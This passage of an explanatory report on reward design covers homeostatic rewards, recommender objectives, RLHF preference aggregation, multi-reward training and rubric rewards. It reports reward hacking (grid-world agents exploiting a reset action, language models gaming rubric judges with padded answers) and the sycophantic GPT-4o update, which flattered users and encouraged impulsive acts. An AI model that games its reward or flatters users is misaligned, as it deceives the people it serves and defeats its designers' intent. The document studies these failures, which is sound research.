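|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore the task in every run, though the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset action. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 would succeed with this penalty. He tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range.

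The total penalty for acting at random may help to explain the jump. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, 91 resets subtract 0.91 from the reward, which is close to the 0.75 that relief can add. At 0.1 per reset, they subtract 9.1, so an agent that keeps acting at random does very badly and has a strong reason to change. Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. At 0.01, the best policy would press the reset once and then solve the task, but most of the trained agents kept pressing it and failed.

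A designer can penalize tampering only if the agent can't change the penalty. In these experiments, the agent could change its needs but not the penalty. A system that can alter its own reward might also be able to alter the penalty.

### No help with exploration

The homeostatic reward might have helped the other agents by making them explore. A growing need acts like a penalty for delay, and the need for new views rewards the agent for looking around. Metoyer tested both ideas and found no benefit from either.

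Agents with growing needs took a median of 311,832 steps to first solve the task, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs stayed at zero once satisfied, so growth did not speed up learning. The next test left out the needs to pick things up and open doors, and compared the remaining need with a standard bonus for new views. With the need, 11 of 20 agents solved the task when the need grew very slowly, and none did when it grew at a rate of 1/160. With the bonus, 17 of 20 solved it. The needs had therefore helped earlier mainly by rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are two steps of the solution.

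This doesn't contradict Dulberg and colleagues' findings. Their agents explored because separate learners favoured different actions, while Metoyer's agents learned from one combined reward. In the four-resource grid, the single network with a combined reward needed a period of random behaviour to do well, while the separate learners did not. Any benefit for exploration therefore seems to come from using separate learners, not from homeostatic reward.

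### What the learner does with a bounded reward

The agents failed to learn the intended behaviour even though it yielded about twice as much reward as the exploit. In most examples of reward hacking, the exploit yields more, so the fault lies in the reward. The proof about bounded reward was right about which policy is best, but it did not cover which policy PPO would find. Anyone who relies on bounded needs for safety has to check both.

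A second failure supports the same conclusion. Without the reset action, some agents in the first task kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. No agent did this at the slow growth rate, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The strategy worked badly, since their other two needs stayed high and their homeostatic return was below zero. The habit disappeared when Metoyer turned off normalisation, which changes how the agent learns but not which behaviour gets the most reward. The habit did not persist in the second task.

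The results are weaker evidence against the claim that bounded needs prevent extreme behaviour. The failed agents wandered about with their needs relieved, which is useless but not dangerous. A better learner would probably do better here, because solving the task gives more reward. But if the reward were unbounded and an exploit could increase it, a better learner would be more likely to find the exploit. If that is right, bounded needs still have an advantage as agents become more capable, but Metoyer used only one algorithm and did not compare stronger and weaker learners.

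He also kept nearly all of PPO's settings the same. One of them slightly rewards varied behaviour, and changing it might matter a good deal because the failed agents acted almost at random. The reset was available at every step and, in most runs, carried no penalty. Real systems may offer fewer chances to tamper and may give feedback more often than once at the end of a task. The two small grid worlds show that a bounded reward can fail in this way, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

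## Objectives in which a repeated reward counts for less

A homeostatic agent values a repeated reward less because one of its internal levels has changed. A designer can also write this decline directly into the objective, without set points or drives. This is useful for recommender systems, which choose the next song, video or post for a user.

Suppose a music app has two songs. A listener gets 10 units of enjoyment from song A and 8 from song B, but 6 fewer from either song if it has just played. Over four plays, A alone yields 10 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22, while alternating yields 10 + 8 + 10 + 8 = 36. An app that searches for the single best song will correctly find that A is better than B and play it every time, giving the listener about 60% of the enjoyment she would get from alternating.

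### Bandits whose payoffs fall and recover

The search for the best song is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In the standard version, each option's average payoff never changes, and regret is the average payoff the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. By that measure, an app that played only A would have no regret.

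Researchers have studied several models in which payoffs fall with use and recover with rest. *Ads that Stick* (2025), a paper on repeated advertisements, describes one by Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica in which an option's payoff rises with the time since its last use. The two songs are a simple case of this model. But because the payoff depends only on the time since the last use, ten plays in a row tire the listener no more than one does.

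Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let satiation build up. Each song has its own habit stock, a satiation level s that starts at 0 and changes at every step:

new s = γ(s + 1) if the song has just played, or γs if it has not

reward for playing the song = b − λs

Here b is the song's reward when satiation is zero, λ is how strongly satiation lowers that reward, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step (not a discount on future rewards). The full model adds random noise to s. With b = 10, λ = 6 and γ = 0.5, four plays in a row yield rewards of 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75. If the song is then not played for three steps, its next play yields about 9.3.

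A greedy app always plays whichever song is worth most at that moment. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the best plan if all songs have the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. The app then cycles through the songs in order, producing variety without any explicit preference for it. The greedy rule also finds the 36 in the two-song example. But if B's fresh value is 3 instead of 8, A is worth 4 after the first play and B only 3, so the greedy app plays A four times and gets 22. Playing A, B, A, A yields 27 because A recovers while B plays.

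Finding the best plan can take a lot of computing, since five songs and 30 plays allow nearly a billion trillion playlists. To shorten this, Liu and colleagues find the best plan for the next few plays, carry it out, and plan again. In a test with five simulated songs, the full 30-play plan took 1,610 seconds to compute. Planning 1 to 15 plays ahead took less than 2 seconds and earned a similar total.

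If the app does not know b, λ and γ, it has to learn them. Liu and colleagues' method plays each song many times in a row, estimates the three numbers from how the rewards fall, and then plans as before. Its total regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T plays, so halving the average loss per play takes about eight times as many plays. They measure regret against the best plan for the next few plays, starting from however satiated the listener already is, so the measure leaves out later losses from boredom the app caused earlier. This matters because the learning phase is tedious. With five songs and 400 plays, the listener would hear each song about a dozen times in a row before the app began to plan.

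The method has been tested only in simulations where satiation followed the assumed equations exactly. The model also assumes that hearing one song doesn't make people tire of others, whereas people who have eaten one food tire somewhat of similar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest adding such connections, as well as options that people like more with repetition.

### Rewards for adding something new

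Some goals depend on the whole collection of things an agent has gathered. Suppose a drone counts gorilla nests and can see 10 from each of two places, but 6 are visible from both. Visiting both places reveals 14 nests, so the second place it visits adds only 4.

A score with this property is called submodular. If F is the score of a collection, and collection Q contains everything in collection P and perhaps more, then for any further item v

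F(P with v) − F(P) ≥ F(Q with v) − F(Q)

A score is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) train agents on such scores. In one task, an agent collects fruit on a grid, with a target number for each kind. If the target is two bananas, a third adds nothing, so a banana can't have a fixed reward.

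Extra state would again solve the problem, but with just 30 places it would have to distinguish more than a billion different collections of places. Prajapat and colleagues instead set the reward for each step to the amount that step adds to the score. The agent's policy can then be quite simple, even though calculating the reward requires a record of the past.

They also prove that the general problem is hard. Under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score in every case, even when actions have certain outcomes. Two weaker guarantees survive:

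- If the agent can go almost directly from any state to any other, an efficient method guarantees about 63% of the best score (1 − 1/e), and ordinary gradient methods guarantee half.
- If every item always keeps at least some fraction of its fresh value, the agent is sure of at least that fraction of the best score. With a minimum of 40%, for example, it gets at least 40%.

The 63% guarantee suits a music app better than a drone, because an app can play any song next, while a drone has to fly to its next location. The other guarantee promises nothing for the fruit task, because a surplus banana adds no value.

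The method did better in practice than these guarantees suggest. In simulations based on nest counts from a gorilla sanctuary in Cameroon, an agent with a fixed reward for each place hovered over the densest area, while agents rewarded for new coverage moved on. A simulated racing car and a four-legged robot learned to stay still under fixed rewards, because they earned the same reward at every step for seeing the same patch of ground, but learned to move when rewarded for new ground. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could give the car a better ordinary reward, so the comparison somewhat favors the new method. Memory still helped in some tasks. In a building with two rooms, an agent that remembered its path learned to explore both, while one without memory mostly explored one.

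### Curved functions of how often things happen

Concave utility reinforcement learning applies diminishing returns to how often each outcome occurs. A concave function, such as the square root, rises less and less steeply. Suppose an app plays song A with probability p and song B with probability 1 − p, and scores √p + √(1 − p). Playing only one song scores 1, while playing each half the time scores about 1.41.

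Fixed rewards cannot reproduce this preference. If A's reward is always higher than B's, playing only A is best, and if the rewards are equal, every mixture is equally good. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore use the slope of the score at the current frequencies as the reward, so it changes with the agent's behaviour. For an app that plays A 90% of the time, the slope is 0.53 for A and 1.58 for B, so the app shifts towards B until the two slopes are equal.

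This approach avoids the hardness of submodular scores. Lin and colleagues prove that their algorithm can come within any chosen error of the best score. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many runs through the environment if the algorithm collects fresh data for each update. Reusing old data reduces this to about four times as many, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from a small extra error caused by keeping policies simple. The proofs assume that known features describe how the environment changes and that the score is smooth, so the square root would need a slight adjustment because its slope is infinite at zero.

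However, a score based on frequencies models satiation poorly. At each time step, Lin and colleagues apply the curve to the probability of each thing happening at that step. The table compares four ways to choose four songs, using the original values of 10 and 8.

| Plan | Average enjoyment | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| Play only A | 22 | 4.00 |
| Alternate, always starting with A | 36 | 4.00 |
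| Toss one coin, then play only A or only B | 18 | 5.66 |
| Toss one coin for the first song, then alternate | 36 | 5.66 |

The two plans with a coin toss give each song a 50% chance at every step, so any score based on those frequencies must rank them equally. But under one plan the listener hears the same song four times, and under the other the listener never hears a repeat. If the state included the last song, the two plans could receive different scores. Prajapat and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, since their score depends on the actual sequence of events, not on average behaviour. The minimum-first and average-first rules for company and rest differed in the same way.

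### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

An app may also need variety because it is uncertain what a listener likes. Suppose she will enjoy only one of two songs, with each equally likely. If the app plays one song, the chance that she enjoys it is one half either way, so ordinary expected reward gives no reason to vary the choice.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective in two ways. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards, and they let the policy make several independent choices and count only the best one under each possible reward. If the app draws two songs, each of them A with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

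½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²]

Suppose a listener is equally likely to prefer A or B, and an app makes two independent draws, choosing A with probability p and B otherwise. If only the best draw counts, the chance of satisfying the listener is 0.5 when the app always draws A and 0.75 when p is one half. A second copy of A adds nothing, so returns diminish within the set of choices. The best amount of variety depends on the app's uncertainty and the number of draws. If there is an 80% chance that the listener prefers A, the best p is 0.8 with two draws and 0.67 with three. The objective needs both uncertainty about the reward and the rule that only the best draw counts. With one known reward, always making the best choice is optimal, and without the best-draw rule, opposite rewards can cancel out.

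The cancellation appeared in a small test with two exactly opposed rewards for the same question, one for odd answers and one for even answers. The model learned nothing from standard training, but with the new objective it produced both kinds of answer. In another test, a language model solved mathematics problems under four rewards for different answer lengths. With the new objective, it gave correct answers in all four length ranges and was as accurate overall as a model with standard training, whose answers mostly fell between 400 and 1,600 characters. Models trained with the new objective also coped better when some of the eight judges scoring their answers were wrong. The exact formula for p assumes that each possible reward has a single correct choice, which is a much simpler case than these tests.

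This kind of variety is unrelated to satiation. Once the app was certain that a listener preferred A, it would play A every time, no matter how often she had just heard it.

### Engagement is not satisfaction

All of these methods need a number for what a person gets from each item. Recommenders usually take it from engagement, such as clicks, shares, replies and watch time, which is an uncertain guide to satisfaction. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that someone may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her, or because she is checking whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. Even with a perfect model of satiation, an app that used watch time as its reward would therefore find the schedule that keeps people watching, whether or not they enjoy it.

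Time spent can also change without a known cause. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) describes an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that the average time Americans spent on the social network X rose by almost 40% from about July 2026, while time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok barely changed. The analyst considered the football World Cup, international tensions, the US elections and faulty data, but no single event explained the pattern. The figures don't show whether users were more satisfied.

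### Effects on variety

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on variety with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, some saw ten podcasts chosen to match their taste in music, and the rest saw the ten most popular among people of their age, sex and country. Personal recommendations led subscribers to play 29% more podcasts, though from a low base of about eight per 100 users. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, not from heavier listening by those who would have tried one anyway.

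Among people who played at least one podcast, those with personal recommendations had a diversity score 11.5% lower, meaning they spread their listening less evenly across categories. This comparison is imperfect because the recommendations also changed who listened, but diversity still fell when Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened with or without them. Listeners also became less like one another. Even the podcasts people found elsewhere in the app were slightly less varied.

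Personalisation can narrow what each person hears, but it does not always. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or raised it, and another by Claussen and colleagues in which they reduced it. The Spotify experiment did not survey listeners about their satisfaction. Another study that Holtz and colleagues cite found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave Spotify, but people who are happy with the service may explore more of it because they are happy. The recommendations also stayed the same throughout the two weeks, so the experiment could not show whether an app that kept learning would have repeated itself more.

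### Effects on satisfaction

Evidence on satisfaction comes mainly from social media. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) with the posts users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

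*Value misalignment of X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, a study in the journal PNAS, suggests one reason. The researchers used a browser extension to record what 715 American users saw in autumn 2024, and compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users said they held. Spider's Web reports that posts from accounts people followed generally matched their values, while the algorithm more often promoted posts that did not. The posts people replied to showed a similar mismatch. People often reply to what they object to, so a feed that treats every reply as interest will tend to show them more of it. Ziv Epstein, one of the study's authors, told 404 Media (2026) that the team had examined why the mismatch arises and found differences between types of engagement.

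A feed without any ranking is not necessarily more satisfying. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that satisfaction drops sharply and engagement can fall by half when people switch to a chronological feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Mosseri has an interest in saying so, since Australia was considering requiring platforms to offer such a feed. But the claim is plausible, because a chronological feed can bury a close friend's news under posts from whoever posts most. Evidence that engagement is a flawed measure of satisfaction does not show that ignoring it would be better.

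### Tests of other rankings

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), news feeds based on young adults' stated preferences resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than a random order did. The engagement-maximising feed gave less priority to trustworthy sources near the top, though both kinds of feed showed a similar amount of news from the other political side. Milli and colleagues, however, found that ranking posts by stated preferences made angry and hostile posts less common but might also have reduced users' exposure to opposing views.

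Researchers have also changed live feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports a similar result in its title, less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Of the 17,095 people who installed the necessary browser extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, so the results may not apply to less patient users.

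Both experiments changed the kind of content people saw, but neither trained a recommender on satisfaction itself. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) added users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires to the training signal for a short-video platform's recommender. In a seven-day test on about 5% of the platform's traffic, reported satisfaction and watch time both rose. Engagement and satisfaction can therefore improve together, at least when a recommender has given satisfaction too little weight. A week is too short to tell whether people would later tire of what they were watching.

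Platforms have also begun to let users give instructions. In October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Meta combines these requests with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when a request and those signals conflict. Someone might ask for less news about an illness and then open the next story about it. If the system ranks stories by a single score, the outcome depends on how much weight the company gives the request relative to the click.

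## One score or several in training language models

A company that trains a language model has to weigh several aims against one another, much as Meta has to weigh users' requests against their clicks. People want answers that are correct, helpful, safe and pleasant to read, and these aims can conflict. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often learn the reward from people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

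1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a single score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, without letting it move too far from the original model.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two answers, then

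chance that a person prefers A to B = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the better answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and 73% prefer B to C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and they predict that 88% will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two. The prediction could be wrong. People might prefer C to A, as with the three apartments, and no set of scores can represent preferences that form a circle.

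The gap also measures how often raters agree, not how much they benefit. If 99% of raters slightly prefer an answer with tidier punctuation, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer an answer because it saves them from a serious mistake, and the rest don't notice it, the gap is 0.4.

### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what the score means when raters disagree for reasons that aren't in the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

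Suppose that reading about the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 unit for each of the richer 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives them a lower score, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

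Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B and the same share prefer A to C, so A's Borda count is 60%. Only 40% prefer B to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B's Borda count is 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. This breaks one of Arrow's conditions, that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

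The score ranks answers by average benefit if the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way, as simple carelessness might. Otherwise, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, however many comparisons it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and warn that relying on the average gives great influence to people with extreme preferences.

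The same problem arises when one rater applies different standards to different questions. In one widely used dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

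| Training data | Harmful answer to a jailbreak scored above the safe one | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model gave the harmful answer a higher score a quarter of the time, because the answer's helpfulness partly made up for the harm. For the last row, the researchers trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. Using the bottom of the range was essential, because the same model did worse than the ordinary one when they used its average score (32.1%).

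Developers who have recorded whether each rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness can take a simpler approach: train a separate reward model for each, then combine the two scores for each answer. They could add the scores, or reject every answer whose harmlessness score is too low. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. They tested only how reward models score answers, not how chatbots trained on those scores would behave.

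*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting raters answer that two options are incomparable. Researchers usually discard such cases. In the paper's model, each option has several hidden scores, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. If one trip is 3 points better on both, a clear preference is likely. If it is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety, the differences add up to 0. Because the two differences are far apart, the model predicts "incomparable" instead of a tie.

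Several scores are harder to learn than one. Drago and colleagues prove that fitting any model with the properties they want is a non-convex problem, so a program that improves its fit step by step may get stuck at a poor solution. The designer also has to know in advance how many objectives there are. Their results are theoretical, but the proposal would preserve information that the usual method loses, such as the hesitation of the people who could not compare two apartments.

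### What the reward leaves out

Even if everyone agreed, a reward might not mention everything they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to a business contract, which can never cover every situation, and argues that a perfect reward is routinely impossible for similar reasons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad the result can be. Their theorem assumes that:

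- The person always prefers more of each thing she cares about.
- These things compete for limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for her.
- Something the reward leaves out can fall low enough to do serious harm.
- The agent keeps going until its reward is as high as it can get.

Under these conditions, the agent eventually pushes her well-being below any given level, as long as the omitted thing can fall far enough. This holds whichever things are mentioned, if even one is missing.

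Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community. Her satisfaction is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. The recommender first moves resources towards these two until all four amounts are 5 and the total is 20. But moving more resources still raises the reward, so the recommender continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

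The loss is limited here because the omitted amounts cannot fall below 0. Real training is limited too, because it stops at some point and developers restrict how far the language model can move from the original. The theorem therefore shows the danger of optimising without limit, but it is not a prediction about every imperfect reward. As with pebbles and paperclips, splitting the reward in two would not help, because the rewards would still omit variety.

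Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could leave everything the reward doesn't cover as it was, but that is difficult when the list is long and partly unknown. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the reward so that it covers what matters most to her at the time. In the example, she would have to step in when all four amounts reached 5. Revising the reward works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for her to react and doesn't waste resources.

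### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to step in like this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day.

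OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with reward signals from several sources, covering criteria such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming sycophantic.

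OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer's total is higher by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If that weight is 0.4 and the primary signal is unchanged, the flattering answer's total is higher by 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

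A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, which may differ from how satisfied they are with the chatbot after a month of following its advice. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

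This is the company's early assessment, not an experiment. Several things changed at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, though, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

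### Normalising each reward before adding

Developers who use several rewards also have to decide when to combine them. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Developers with several rewards usually add them up before calculating the advantage.

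Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards before it calculates advantages. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for using the right format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both points, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO instead calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so the second answer gets +1.41 if it earns both points and +0.71 if it earns one. It then rescales the totals across all the questions in a batch. GDPO still combines the rewards into one number before updating the model, but one step later than GRPO does.

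GDPO still lets one reward cancel another. Suppose two of three answers are correct but badly formatted, and the third is wrong but well formatted. With equal weights, the advantages for correctness and formatting are exact opposites and add up to zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO preserves the differences in such a case, but it does so only for each reward separately, before the advantages are added.

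Normalising also changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. If four of eight answers are correct and only one has the right format, the format point counts for about 1.5 times as much as the correctness point, because fewer answers earned it. For another question, the reverse could be true. The hiring committee faced the same problem when it divided each gap by the range among the applicants.

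In the experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. The researchers trained a small model to use software tools, five times with each method. With GDPO, 80.7% of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3% with GRPO, and 32.8% of its tool calls were right, compared with 30.2%. For a model twice the size, the format advantage was only 0.6 percentage points. At least two other groups have adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it for a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search system.

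Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward weights work as intended. They rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers short. Brevity is much easier to learn than accuracy, so the model learned it first, and its accuracy initially fell. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often its answers were too long. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, as these results on a set of competition problems show.

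| When brevity earned a reward | Correct: GRPO, GDPO | Too long: GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 50.2%, 53.1% | 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Only if the answer was correct | 53.3%, 57.7% | 29.2%, 12.3% |

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of these problems, but 85.6% of its answers were too long. Only GDPO with the conditional reward made its answers both more accurate and shorter.

### Checklists whose items add up

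For questions without a single right answer, many developers now use a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain or avoid. A second language model, the judge, checks each item. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the items the answer meets, so the separate checks become one number before the training algorithm compares answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways this goes wrong. The first is that a weak judge gives credit for rubric items that an answer does not meet. They trained models on medical questions and had three stronger models check the items for which the trained model had just begun to get credit. With a weak judge, all three rejected 39% of these items early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, all three rejected 15–21% throughout.

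The second problem remained even with the strong judge. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubrics. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or being correct. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suspect that the rubrics left out too much of what makes an answer bad.

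*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up the item scores is itself a mistake. If a reminder to drink water earns as much as telling the user to call an ambulance, the model can miss the emergency and recover the lost points with easy advice. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained on such a sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria doctors had written for the case.

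The researchers trained the same small model on the same medical checklists, changing only how they turned the items into a reward. They then scored its answers for coverage, using detailed checklists like those in training, and for appropriateness, using criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training.

| How the items became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
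| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of groups, each counting only if all its items hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that cancels it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the score that developers usually report but more than halved appropriateness. Grouping the items recovered about a third of that loss without rewording them. Suppose an emergency referral and a reminder to drink water each earn 1 point, and the model gives the referral only 10% of the time. Under a sum, always adding the reminder raises the expected reward by 1. If the two are grouped, so that they earn 2 points together and nothing apart, the reminder adds only 0.2. Grouping is like counting only the lowest score within each group.

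No other change helped in the same way. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, but only because it stopped the model from learning. Training on good example answers from the same dataset, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the medical material did not cause the low score.

These results are good evidence that how signals are combined matters, at least for the two model sizes tested. But they do not favour several signals over one, since the judge that read the whole list and gave a single overall score did about as well as the most elaborate grouping. All the trained models in the table stayed well below the untrained one, which suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues are partly right about omissions. In science, regrouping the original items or rewriting them one by one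 recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In creative writing, even the weighted sum improved the answers, and the researchers do not know why.

### Strict priority among criteria

A developer can also give some criteria priority over the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric that marks certain items as essential. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to 0 if an answer fails any essential item or only partly meets two or more. Doing well on the other items therefore can't make up for failing an essential one, even though the signals still become one number before training compares the answers.

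*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a priority rule to train a small model to propose scientific research. Its checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four secondary ones, such as writing and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets.

As printed, this rule does not give the primary items priority. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary items earns 7. If it also meets a fourth primary item, its reward falls to 4, and a proposal that meets all five earns only 5. Even so, the trained model did better than the original on most items after both had revised their proposals in response to criticism. The method was sound in 58% of the trained model's proposals, compared with 39% of the original's, although only 18% kept to the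 length limits, compared with 33%. This comparison does not show whether the priority rule helped, because the original model had no such training.

### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

Different users may want different trade-offs. A developer who trains one model for each set of weights could still miss some good compromises because, like the balanced week of company and rest, they do not come first under any weights. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how many such compromises each method finds, using small game worlds instead of language models.

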